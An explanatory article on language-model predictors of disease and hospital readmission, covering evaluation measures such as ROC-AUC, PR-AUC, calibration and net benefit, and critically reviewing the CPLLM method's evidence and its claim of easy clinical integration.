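# Safety and assurance of fine-tuned language models used to predict disease and hospital readmission

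## What a clinical risk predictor is and how one is judged

A clinical risk predictor is software that gives a patient a probability of some health event, or a score that stands for one. Diagnostic predictors estimate whether a patient has a disease now, while prognostic predictors estimate what will happen later. A common prognostic target is readmission, a return to hospital within a set time after discharge, usually 30 days. For decades researchers wrote predictors as statistical formulas and short points tables. Since about 2019 they have also built them from language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words and then adapted to other tasks. Staff may treat a patient differently because of a prediction, so a predictor's safety depends on what staff do with the prediction as well as whether it is right.

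### From the record to a score

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman enters hospital through the emergency department with heart failure and goes home six days later. Her electronic health record (EHR) contains diagnosis codes, laboratory results, prescriptions and the notes doctors and nurses wrote during the stay. It shows two emergency visits in the past six months and two earlier admissions in the past year. On her last day, her haemoglobin is slightly low, at 11 g/dL, and her sodium is normal. She scores 3 on the Charlson index, which adds up points for chronic diseases.

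Two widely used tables, the LACE index and the HOSPITAL score, turn facts like these into a score. Robinson and Hudali (2017) print both in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*. LACE stands for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidity and emergency visits. On LACE, the patient gets 4 points for her six days, 3 for the emergency admission, 3 for her chronic diseases and 2 for her emergency visits, for a total of 12 out of 19. Robinson and Hudali treat 10 or more as high risk. On the HOSPITAL score, she gets 1 point for low haemoglobin, 1 for an urgent admission, 2 for her earlier admissions and 2 for staying at least five days. Her total of 6 out of 13 means intermediate risk, about 10%, even though the same record puts her at high risk on LACE.

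A ward doctor or discharge nurse would typically see the score shortly before the patient leaves. The review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* lists what staff can then offer: a clinic visit within seven days, a home nurse, phone calls to check symptoms, and remote monitoring. The hospital doesn't have enough staff to offer these to everyone, so the score helps it choose who gets them. The same review warns against deciding on the LACE index alone, because it leaves out social support, depression, memory problems and whether patients take their medicines.

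Hospitals have a financial reason to want such scores. Robinson and Hudali report that nearly 20% of patients on Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, return within 30 days, at a cost of nearly $20 billion a year. Since October 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has cut payments to hospitals with excess readmissions. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the agency counts unplanned returns after four conditions (heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) and two kinds of surgery (coronary bypass and planned hip or knee replacement). It compares each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients poor enough to qualify for full Medicaid as well. The cut can reach 3% and applies to the base payment for every traditional Medicare stay,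 whatever the illness. A rule of 31 July adds sepsis, which will affect payments from fiscal 2030, according to CMS's fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Most penalties are small. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* that 70.1% of hospitals would lose less than 1% in fiscal 2026.

It is uncertain how many of these readmissions a hospital could prevent. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2020) cites an estimate that 76% are avoidable, while *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* cites 30%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, even a perfect predictor of readmission would mostly identify patients whose readmission extra follow-up could not prevent.

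### From points tables to language models

LACE's developers used data from 4,812 patients at 11 community hospitals in Ontario. Anyone can compute the index by hand. Point tables like this usually come from regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. The points are roughly those weights, rounded. According to *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), regression prevailed for decades before interest grew in tree-based methods and neural networks. A tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. These methods can pick up combinations that a simple sum misses, such as a laboratory value that matters only in patients with a certain disease. They work best on data arranged in tidy columns, but much of what doctors know about a patient is in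 the notes.

ClinicalBERT, first released in 2019, was an early attempt to use the notes directly. Huang and colleagues started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia and books. Before training it to predict readmission, they trained it to fill in hidden words in notes from intensive care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. It then filled in 86% of hidden words correctly, compared with 50% for the original BERT.

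The next step was fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task. Here each example is a set of notes labeled 1 if the patient returned within 30 days and 0 if not. The network converts a stretch of notes into a list of 768 numbers, and a small added classifier turns the list into a probability. Training compares that probability with the label and adjusts the weights of both the classifier and the language network to make the predicted probability closer to the label. ClinicalBERT was trained on the full set of examples three times. It could process only 512 word fragments at once, so Huang and colleagues cut longer notes into pieces and combined the highest predicted risk for any piece with the average over all of them. The first stage of training needs no labels, which is useful because the researchers had about two million notes but only 2,963 admissions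 followed by a readmission, too few to teach a network medical English from scratch.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as trained to predict the next word. Developers then adapt them by fine-tuning or by showing them a few examples. The guideline also notes that the data behind older, purpose-built predictors usually reflect how common the disease is among the patients in question, while a general model's training text may not.

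### What the measures mean

In this invented example, a hospital runs a predictor on 1,000 discharges and flags every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more. That cut-off is the *threshold*.

| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all patients who have the event, here 150 of 1,000, or 15%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the event whom the predictor flags, here 90 of 150, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 90 of 300, or 30%. A nurse who phones all 300 flagged patients will call 210 people who would have stayed at home anyway, and 60 people who do return will get no call. A lower threshold would flag more of those 60 but require more calls.

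Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on one threshold. *ROC-AUC*, also known as the C statistic, is the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it. This example has 150 × 850 = 127,500 such pairs, and ROC-AUC is the share that the predictor ranks correctly. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of event-free patients wrongly flagged, as the threshold falls. The table gives one point on that curve, where sensitivity is 60% and 25% of event-free patients are wrongly flagged.

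*PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity. Random ranking gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, 0.15 here, so readers need to know the test set's base rate to interpret a PR-AUC. PPV also depends on the base rate, so a value measured in one population may not hold in another. If only 8% of patients returned and the predictor still flagged 60% of them and 25% of the others, its PPV would fall from 30% to about 17%, with no change in ROC-AUC.

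ClinicalBERT's results show how much the base rate can affect PPV. With discharge summaries as input, the model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.714 and a PR-AUC of 0.701. At a threshold where 80% of flagged patients were readmitted, it caught 24% of all readmissions. But only 2,963 of the 45,321 admissions in the full cohort (6.5%) led to a readmission, and a PR-AUC of 0.701 is hard to reconcile with such a low base rate. It suggests that the test set had about as many readmitted patients as others, though Huang and colleagues do not state the proportion. If the two groups were equal in size, the same threshold applied to the full cohort would give a PPV of about 22% instead of 80%. Huang and colleagues chose the 80% level to limit alarm fatigue, also called alert fatigue, which is the tendency of staff to ignore alerts when many are false or useless.

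ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both measure *discrimination*, which is how well a predictor ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risk agrees with observed risk. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of readmission should be readmitted. The usual check is a plot of observed against predicted risk. A predictor can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk would not change the ranking.

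The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. A low score is easy to get when the event is rare. Robinson and Hudali tested LACE on 432 discharges from a hospital in Springfield, Illinois, and took its Brier score of 0.082 as a sign of good overall performance. Only 35 of those discharges led to a readmission, so giving every patient the same risk of 8.1% would have scored 0.074, which is better.

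*Net benefit* brings in the consequences of acting. Its formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t)

where TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the event), FP the number of false positives (flagged patients who do not), n the number of all patients and t the threshold. The last term is the odds of the threshold, and it sets how much a false positive counts. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains it with a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not below that. At exactly 20% he is indifferent. Four times out of five the biopsy would be needless, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Each false positive then costs a quarter of what a true positive is worth, and 0.2/0.8 is a quarter.

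For the 1,000 discharges at a threshold of 20%, net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210 × 0.25 = 0.0375, equivalent to finding 37 or 38 returning patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody gives zero, and flagging everybody gives 0.150 − 0.850 × 0.25 = −0.0625, so the predictor does better than either. If follow-up took more resources and the hospital thought it worthwhile only at a risk of 30% or more, the same 300 flags would have a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the threshold axis as "preference", since people can reasonably differ about the risk at which to act.

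### The stages of evidence

All these measures depend heavily on which patients the predictor is tested on. Developers usually begin with internal validation, in which they test the model on patients set aside from the development data before training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples, but it fails if information leaks between the training and test sets. Huang and colleagues kept test notes out of the pre-training, but they describe splitting the data by admission, so a patient with two admissions could appear in both sets.

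The next test uses later patients from the same hospital. Treatments and record-keeping change over time, sometimes abruptly. US hospitals, for example, switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. Randomly splitting old records into training and test sets hides the effect of such changes because both sets cover the same years.

External validation tests a predictor on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. LACE had a ROC-AUC of 0.684 in Ontario but only 0.58 in Springfield, where the confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.68 includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. The Springfield patients were much sicker, with an average Charlson score of about 4.5 against 0.5 in Ontario, and the cut-off of 10 labelled as high risk roughly four in five of the patients who did not return. Part of the drop may instead come from how readmissions were counted, because Robinson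 and Hudali could count only returns to the same hospital, while the Ontario researchers contacted patients to ask. The HOSPITAL score did better on the same Springfield discharges, at 0.75, even though only about one patient in ten had a haemoglobin result from the day of discharge and the researchers counted the missing results as normal. There were only 35 readmissions in Springfield, so neither the 0.58 nor the 0.75 is precise.

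A silent test runs the predictor on live patients without showing its output to staff. It reveals whether the inputs are available when the score is due. Tests on old records cannot show this, because every document is already in the archive. ClinicalBERT, for example, did best with discharge summaries, but Huang and colleagues note that doctors may write these after the patient has gone home. With notes from the first two or three days of the stay, its ROC-AUC was about 0.67. Hiding the scores also prevents them from changing the outcomes used to judge the predictor. If staff acted on a score and helped a patient avoid readmission, the prediction would look like a false alarm.

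The last stage is a trial of how the predictor affects patients. Researchers compare patients whose staff see the score with patients whose staff do not, ideally assigned at random, and count readmissions, deaths and added work. The trial tests the predictor and the follow-up together, and either can fail. Robinson and Hudali cite a meta-analysis in which no single intervention was enough to prevent readmission.

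A predictor that passes a stage once may still fail at other hospitals or in later years. As Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Their 27-item guideline lists what authors should report so that readers can judge how far the evidence for a predictor goes, including where the data came from, how the outcome was defined, how missing values were handled, and how well the model performs overall and in key groups of patients. They refer readers to separate guidelines for live evaluations (DECIDE-AI) and trials (CONSORT-AI). TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, adds items specific to language models, including the model's version and last training date, the fine-tuning procedure, any prompts, and how the authors obtained probabilities and chose thresholds.

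PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, gives reviewers 34 questions. They cover data leakage, whether the evaluation measured calibration and net benefit as well as discrimination, and whether developers who altered the mix of cases for training recalibrated the model afterwards. PROBAST+AI also has reviewers check that every input would be available when the model is used. A readmission predictor that needs the discharge summary may well fail this check.

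## CPLLM: a general language model fine-tuned to predict disease and readmission

CPLLM (Clinical Prediction with Large Language Models) is a method for turning a general language model into a risk predictor by fine-tuning it on lists of medical codes. Ben Shoham and Rappoport (2023), of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, introduced it in the preprint *CPLLM*. *PLOS Digital Health* published a revised version, *CPLLM: Clinical prediction with large language models*, in December 2024. The larger of their two base models has more than 100 times as many parameters as ClinicalBERT, and they gave it no extra training on hospital text before fine-tuning. They reported higher PR-AUC and ROC-AUC than earlier methods and wrote that hospitals could easily build the method into clinical work. Their results mostly support the claim of higher scores but provide little evidence that hospitals could easily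 adopt the method.

### From codes to a probability

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Earlier language models that make predictions from coded records, such as Med-BERT, treat each code as an index number, so they can learn that two codes both concern the kidneys only from patient records. CPLLM replaces each code with its written description. For example, the ICD-9 codes 486, 428.0 and 584.9 become text naming pneumonia, congestive heart failure and acute kidney failure. These words are common in a general language model's training text, so the model starts with some information about how the conditions relate.

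The prompt contains the descriptions, a general instruction and the name of the disease to predict. For readmission, the prompt lists drugs and procedures as well as diagnoses. Each training example pairs one prompt with a label of 1 or 0.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. An uncommon medical term may be split into several fragments. For the disease tasks, Ben Shoham and Rappoport added descriptions missing from the vocabulary as new tokens, then trained with and without them to compare. The new tokens improved results in 9 of 12 measurements. On chronic kidney disease, the larger model did slightly better without them.

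That larger model was Llama 2, a general model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The smaller one, BioMedLM, has 2.7 billion and comes from biomedical papers. Adjusting all 13 billion parameters would take far more memory than one graphics card usually has, so Ben Shoham and Rappoport used QLoRA, which saves memory in two ways. It stores the original weights at low precision, typically 4 bits each instead of 16, and keeps them fixed. It then adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

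W′ = W + s × BA

Here B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns and B has 8 columns, training adjusts about 82,000 numbers instead of 26 million. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for a disease task took about a day on one graphics card, and BioMedLM took about two hours.

Llama 2 normally gives a probability for every token that could come next. CPLLM adds a classification layer that scores only two answers, 0 and 1, and these scores are converted into a probability p that the patient has the event. The training penalty is −log p for a patient who has the event and −log(1 − p) for one who does not. If a patient turns out to have the disease, the penalty is 4.6 for a prediction of 1% and 0.7 for a prediction of 50%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive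 AI models to support medical decisions*, call this kind of penalty strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities get the best score on average.

The way Ben Shoham and Rappoport chose the final model weakens that safeguard. They trained for six epochs (four for readmission) and kept the version with the highest PR-AUC on a validation set. PR-AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a version with exaggerated probabilities would be chosen over one with sensible probabilities if its ranking were slightly better.

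### The patients and the outcomes

The data came from the MIMIC-IV database, which covers Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the eICU-CRD database, which covers intensive care at many US hospitals. Ben Shoham and Rappoport used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

| Task | Database | Patients after exclusions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease at the next admission | MIMIC-IV | 26,161 | 8.2% |
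| Acute and unspecified renal failure at the next admission | MIMIC-IV | 26,736 | 19.5% |
| Adult respiratory failure as the next diagnosis | eICU-CRD | 56,419 | 14.5% |
| Readmission within 15 days | MIMIC-IV | not reported | not reported |
| Readmission within 5 days | eICU-CRD | not reported | not reported |

For the disease tasks, the CPLLM study excluded patients who already had the disease at their first visit or first diagnosis, as well as MIMIC-IV patients with only one visit and eICU-CRD patients with only one diagnosis. These exclusions cut the MIMIC-IV group from 84,453 patients to about 26,000. A hospital could not make the same selection, because it does not know at discharge which patients will ever be admitted again. It would have to run the predictor on everyone, including the many patients who never return and so are never diagnosed at a later admission. The base rate would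 therefore be lower than in the table, which would lower the PPV.

Most patient histories were short. The median MIMIC-IV patient had one earlier visit and 11 diagnoses, and the median eICU-CRD patient had only one diagnosis. In a typical respiratory failure case, the model therefore received one diagnosis and predicted whether the next would be respiratory failure. Ben Shoham and Rappoport present long inputs as a strength of CPLLM, since Llama 2 accepts 4,096 tokens and Med-BERT only 512, but they acknowledge that their data contained no histories long enough to test this. The disease tasks also have no time limit. The next diagnosis in intensive care may come within minutes, and the next admission may come years later, so staff cannot tell from a high score how soon they would need to act.

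For readmission, Ben Shoham and Rappoport followed the definitions in PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for health prediction. Its code drops each patient's last visit, because there is no later visit to measure to. It labels each remaining visit 1 if the next one began fewer than 15 days after it (5 days for eICU-CRD), and otherwise 0. The predictor therefore only has to separate patients who come back soon from patients who come back later, whereas a discharge nurse needs to separate early returners from everyone else, including patients who never come back.

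The code also counts days from admission to admission. A patient who stayed 16 days and returned the morning after discharge would get the label 0. A newer version of PyHealth counts from discharge, and Ben Shoham and Rappoport do not state which version they used. Neither window matches the 30 days Medicare uses for its penalties.

### Results against the baselines

On the disease tasks, Ben Shoham and Rappoport compared CPLLM with Med-BERT, a neural network called Retain, and logistic regression, which uses only the presence of each code and not the order. On readmission, they compared it with Retain and three other neural networks (ConCare, Deepr and GRASP). The table gives percentages for the Llama 2 version of CPLLM and for the best baseline on each measure.

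| Task | PR-AUC, CPLLM | PR-AUC, best baseline | ROC-AUC, CPLLM | ROC-AUC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 35.96 ± 0.38 | 35.05 (logistic regression) | 76.41 ± 0.26 | 75.41 ± 0.07 (Med-BERT) |
| Chronic kidney disease | 33.99 ± 1.26 | 33.37 ± 0.89 (Med-BERT) | 83.03 ± 0.51 | 83.12 ± 0.17 (Med-BERT) |
| Acute renal failure | 45.44 ± 0.84 | 43.60 ± 0.41 (Retain) | 78.50 ± 0.68 | 77.49 (logistic regression) |
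| Readmission, MIMIC-IV | 68.99 ± 0.50 | 67.52 ± 0.70 (ConCare) | 68.16 ± 0.38 | 67.24 ± 0.27 (ConCare) |
| Readmission, eICU-CRD | 94.12 ± 0.70 | 93.81 ± 0.42 (Deepr) | 77.92 ± 1.03 | 77.81 ± 0.39 (Deepr) |

The gains are small. The 0.9-point PR-AUC gain on respiratory failure means that about one more in every 100 flagged patients has the disease, averaged over all levels of sensitivity. On eICU-CRD readmission, the intervals for CPLLM and Deepr overlap almost completely. The intervals also overlap on chronic kidney disease, where BioMedLM had the best ROC-AUC (83.40) and Llama 2 trailed Med-BERT slightly.

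These intervals understate the uncertainty. Ben Shoham and Rappoport trained each model three times, and the intervals describe how much the score varied between runs. They leave out the variation that comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. The kidney disease test set, a fifth of the patients, has about 5,200 people, of whom about 430 had the disease. For a ROC-AUC of 0.83, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of about ±2.4 points, nearly five times the reported ±0.51. Comparing two models on the same patients removes some of this error, but a difference of 0.1 points would still be meaningless. Three runs are also too few to estimate even the variation from training reliably. BioMedLM without the added tokens had an interval of ±4.36 on kidney disease PR-AUC, which shrank to ±1.77 after two more runs.

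Med-BERT was also at a disadvantage. Its developers trained it on a large collection of patient records and cannot release the weights for privacy reasons, so Ben Shoham and Rappoport had to train their own copy on MIMIC-IV. They report this limitation in the journal version but not in the preprint. They suggest that CPLLM did better because its base models are larger and were trained on more text. Their results only weakly support this, since BioMedLM has about a fifth of Llama 2's parameters and came within half a point of its PR-AUC on all three diseases.

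### The base rate behind a PR-AUC of 94

Random ranking gives a PR-AUC equal to the base rate, so a PR-AUC of 94% is hard to judge without the base rate. The preprint reports no base rates. The journal version gives them for the three diseases but not for readmission.

The nearest published readmission rate for MIMIC-IV comes from *RePrompT*, in which Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested another language-model predictor. In their selection of MIMIC-IV patients, 53.5% of the examples were readmissions. Retain, which both teams used as a baseline, got a ROC-AUC of 67.0 and a PR-AUC of 69.0 on these patients. Ben Shoham and Rappoport found close values of 66.9 and 67.3, so the two groups of patients probably had similar readmission rates.

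The two AUCs also allow a rough estimate of the base rate. Suppose the scores of patients with and without the event follow two bell curves of equal width. The ROC-AUC then determines the distance between the curves, and only one base rate will produce the reported PR-AUC. This gives a readmission rate of about 53% for MIMIC-IV and about 83% for eICU-CRD. On two tasks with known base rates, the method gives about 7% for chronic kidney disease (actually 8.2%) and 13% for respiratory failure (actually 14.5%), so it is accurate enough for this purpose.

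If the estimate for eICU-CRD is right, random scores would have reached a PR-AUC of about 83%, so CPLLM's 94% is much less impressive than it looks. The same predictions had a ROC-AUC of 78%. Base rates are this high because the task includes only visits that were followed by another visit. In the full cohort used for ClinicalBERT, 6.5% of admissions led to a readmission.

RePrompT also shows how much a low base rate can lower PR-AUC. On MIMIC-IV, its ROC-AUC was similar for readmission (0.706) and death (0.673), but its PR-AUC was 0.728 for readmission and 0.036 for death, because only 1.3% of the examples were deaths. Relative to chance, the PR-AUC for death is the better of the two.

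### The claim of easy integration

The preprint's abstract and the journal version both state that hospitals can easily implement CPLLM and integrate it into the clinical process. The author summary in *PLOS Digital Health* goes further, predicting informed decisions that lead to "better outcomes".

Both of CPLLM's base models can run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records need not leave the building. CPLLM also needs less information than Med-BERT, which requires the length of each stay and a record of which diagnoses belong to which visit. These features make the software easier to install, but they do not affect whether its predictions would help a patient.

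The journal version adds the disease base rates, the note about Med-BERT, and ROC and precision-recall curves for two of the tasks. It still has no calibration results or proposed threshold. It gives no results by age, sex or race, although accuracy can differ between groups. It does not test a model on patients from a later period or on hospitals other than those it was trained on. Nobody ran the predictor during live patient care or measured its effect on care.

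The diagnosis codes may also arrive too late. MIMIC-IV does not record when each diagnosis was made, and Ben Shoham and Rappoport note that staff sometimes document diagnoses at the end of an admission. If the codes are final only after the patient has left, CPLLM cannot produce a readmission score in time for the nurse to arrange a home visit. A silent test would show within days whether this happens.

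### The same ranking, worse decisions

Higher AUCs don't guarantee better decisions, which makes the missing calibration results more important. The earlier example of 1,000 discharges shows why. The hospital offers follow-up at a predicted risk of 20% or more, and the predictor flags 300 patients, of whom 90 return. Suppose the predictor sorts all the patients into three bands and gives everyone in a band the same probability.

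| Band | Patients | Returned within 30 days | Calibrated prediction | Inflated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 90 | 30% | 49% |
| Middle | 300 | 40 | 13% | 26% |
| Low | 400 | 20 | 5% | 11% |

The calibrated predictions match the observed readmission rate in each band. The inflated predictions come from multiplying every patient's odds of readmission by 2.25. This doesn't change how the patients are ranked by risk, so both versions have a ROC-AUC of 0.72 and a PR-AUC of 0.26.

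The decisions change a great deal. With inflated predictions, the middle band crosses the 20% threshold and the hospital flags 600 patients instead of 300. It catches 130 of the 150 who return, up from 90, and makes 470 needless calls, up from 210. Net benefit falls from 0.0375 to

0.130 − 0.470 × 0.25 = 0.0125

The hospital chose 20% because it was willing to make four needless calls to reach one returning patient. In the middle band it makes 260 needless calls to reach 40 returning patients, or 6.5 for each. A predictor that flags 600 patients would have to catch all 150 returning patients to match the original net benefit. A new model could therefore score higher than an old one on both AUCs and still lead to worse decisions. If the inflation were severe enough to flag everyone, net benefit would be −0.0625, and the hospital would do better without a predictor.

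Underestimating risk can be just as serious as overestimating it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both AUCs unchanged, but surgeons following the output would withhold advanced surgery even from women who almost certainly have cancer.

Miscalibration does not always do this much damage. Van Calster and colleagues tested the real ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Its net benefit was still higher than that of giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one, at every threshold doctors considered reasonable (5% to 40%). Calibration revealed the fault and net benefit showed that its consequences were limited, but neither measure is available for CPLLM.

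### The dispute over PR-AUC

Ben Shoham and Rappoport made PR-AUC their main measure because they considered ROC-AUC less suitable under class imbalance, when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Others commonly share this view, pointing out that when an event is rare, a predictor can have a high ROC-AUC while most of its alerts are false. PR-AUC is lower in such cases because it includes PPV, and they think this gives a fairer picture of performance.

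McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the view is wrong. They rewrite the two measures so that the difference is easy to see. Take each patient who has the event and use her predicted risk as the threshold t. Let FPR(t) be the share of event-free patients above t, F(t) the share of all patients above t, and b the base rate. Averaging over the patients who have the event,

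ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

ROC-AUC weights all false positives equally, but PR-AUC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking because it divides by F(t), which is small when the threshold is high.

In an invented example, ten patients are ranked from highest to lowest predicted risk, and the two who have the event are second and eighth. ROC-AUC is 0.56 and PR-AUC, calculated as average precision, is 0.38. Moving the second patient up to first raises ROC-AUC to 0.63, and moving the eighth up to seventh instead raises it by the same amount. PR-AUC rises to 0.63 with the first change but only to 0.39 with the second.

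Which correction matters more depends on how the hospital will use the ranking. If it can offer only one follow-up visit, it should care about who is ranked first. If it is screening for a dangerous disease and wants to miss as few cases as possible, the patient ranked eighth is at risk of being overlooked, and PR-AUC gives her little weight. The rarity of the disease does not by itself determine which metric to use. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC for comparing models before their use is known, and also when missed cases do serious harm. They recommend PR-AUC when false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

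They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing models by PR-AUC favours groups in which the event is more common. One condition, which real predictors rarely meet, is perfect calibration in the group with the lower rate. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for PR-AUC sometimes worsened the ranking in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the effect was mild, and inconsistent where the groups had similar base rates. Results by group would have been especially useful because Ben Shoham and Rappoport used PR-AUC to choose which version of each model to keep.

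McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated the common view. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. They most often miscited a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative than the ROC curve but did not claim that the area under it is a better measure. Ben Shoham and Rappoport cite the same paper. They also suggest that the rarity of kidney disease in their data made the ROC-AUCs higher and closer together, although a lower base rate does not in itself raise ROC-AUC.

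In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the needs of clinical decisions. They assessed 32 measures on whether the correct probabilities would get the best expected score, and on whether the measure either reflects only statistical accuracy or properly accounts for the harms of errors. PR-AUC fails the second test because it ignores patients correctly predicted not to have the event, yet doesn't weigh the harm of a false alarm. They recommend reporting ROC-AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event. Of these, CPLLM's evaluation includes ROC-AUC.

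### AUC as a first filter

ROC-AUC is still worth checking first, because a hospital can often correct a model's probabilities without changing the model, but not its ranking of patients. The usual correction, logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to local outcomes, one that shifts every patient's log-odds and one that scales them. In the inflated example, subtracting 0.81 from each patient's log-odds restores the correct probabilities and the net benefit of 0.0375. No such adjustment would help a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.5. ROC-AUC is also easy to calculate, and it doesn't require agreement on thresholds or on how to weigh false alarms against missed cases, which developers seldom have at an early stage. It makes sense to discard models that rank patients poorly before spending months on the rest of the evaluation.

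Sometimes ranking is nearly all that matters. A hospital with enough nurses for 300 calls could phone the 300 patients with the highest scores, and inflating the probabilities would not change who gets a call. This is probably the strongest defence of CPLLM's evaluation, since many readmission programmes have a fixed number of places. But the hospital would need to know how many of those 300 patients are readmitted, whereas both AUCs average over cut-offs it will never use. It would also need to know whether the calls are worth making. If only 45 of the 300 were readmitted, net benefit at the 20% threshold would be −0.019, and the nurses' time would be better used elsewhere.

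A low ROC-AUC can be a reason to reject a predictor, but ROC-AUC alone is not enough to accept one. Van Calster and colleagues state that no ROC-AUC value shows that a model is useful. On respiratory failure, logistic regression and CPLLM have ROC-AUCs of 74.7 and 76.4, so any sensible ROC-AUC cutoff would keep both. Choosing between them would require the calibration and net benefit of each, along with the cost of running a model with 13 billion parameters. For readmission, even a cutoff is hard to apply, because the ROC-AUC of 68 comes only from patients who eventually came back. It could be higher or lower among all discharges.

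Good calibration would not be enough to show that the model is safe either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a predictor can have good discrimination or calibration after release and still harm patients, through what they call self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, doctors might stop offering an intensive treatment to patients with a poor predicted chance of survival. Some patients who would have lived with treatment then die, and their deaths make the predictions look accurate.

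### Language models against conventional models since CPLLM

Researchers have since tested much newer language models, and the results depend on the kind of data. Brown, Yan and colleagues concluded in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (March 2025) that language models did worse than conventional models trained on local records. Zhu, Gao and colleagues published a broader comparison, *ClinicRealm* (April 2026), covering 15 large language models, 5 smaller BERT-type models and 11 conventional models. Most of the largest language models answered from a prompt alone, without training on the task. The table shows some of their results for readmission within 30 days on MIMIC-IV, including figures from an earlier preprint by Zhu and colleagues.

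| Input | Model | Training on the task | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | none | 87.6 |
| Discharge summaries | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | none | 86.3 |
| Discharge summaries | GatorTron (BERT type) | fine-tuned | 76.0 |
| Structured measurements | LSTM (conventional neural network) | full training set | 82.5 |
| Structured measurements | DeepSeek-R1 | none | 73.9 |
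| Structured measurements | ConCare (conventional neural network) | 10 patients | 70.3 |
| Structured measurements | GPT-5 | none | 65.7 |
| Both | GPT-5 | none | 73.8 |

On written notes, the best general models without fine-tuning now beat fine-tuned BERT-type models by about ten points. On structured data, conventional models still lead when trained on many patients, and language models are competitive only when there are very few. GPT-5 did worse with notes and structured data together than with notes alone. CPLLM fine-tunes a language model on structured codes, a combination Zhu and colleagues did not test.

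The exact rankings deserve some caution because the test set had only 200 patients, 53 of them counted as readmitted, and the standard deviation of each leading score is between three and four points. The five-point gap between o3-mini-high and the LSTM could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also counted death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. A discharge summary that mentions hospice care could make such a death easy to predict, which may explain part of the advantage of notes. Performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on another. In the preprint, DeepSeek-R1 had the best ROC-AUC for identifying hospital deaths from discharge summaries, 97.6, but scored only 58.2 for predicting readmission from the same kind of document.

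RePrompT combines language models with a conventional network. One language model summarises the patient's notes and codes, the conventional network encodes the codes, and a second, smaller language model takes the summary and the encoding as input. On MIMIC-IV readmission, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.706, against 0.670 for Retain, the best conventional baseline. Conventional models like Retain use only the codes, so some of the gain may come from the notes.

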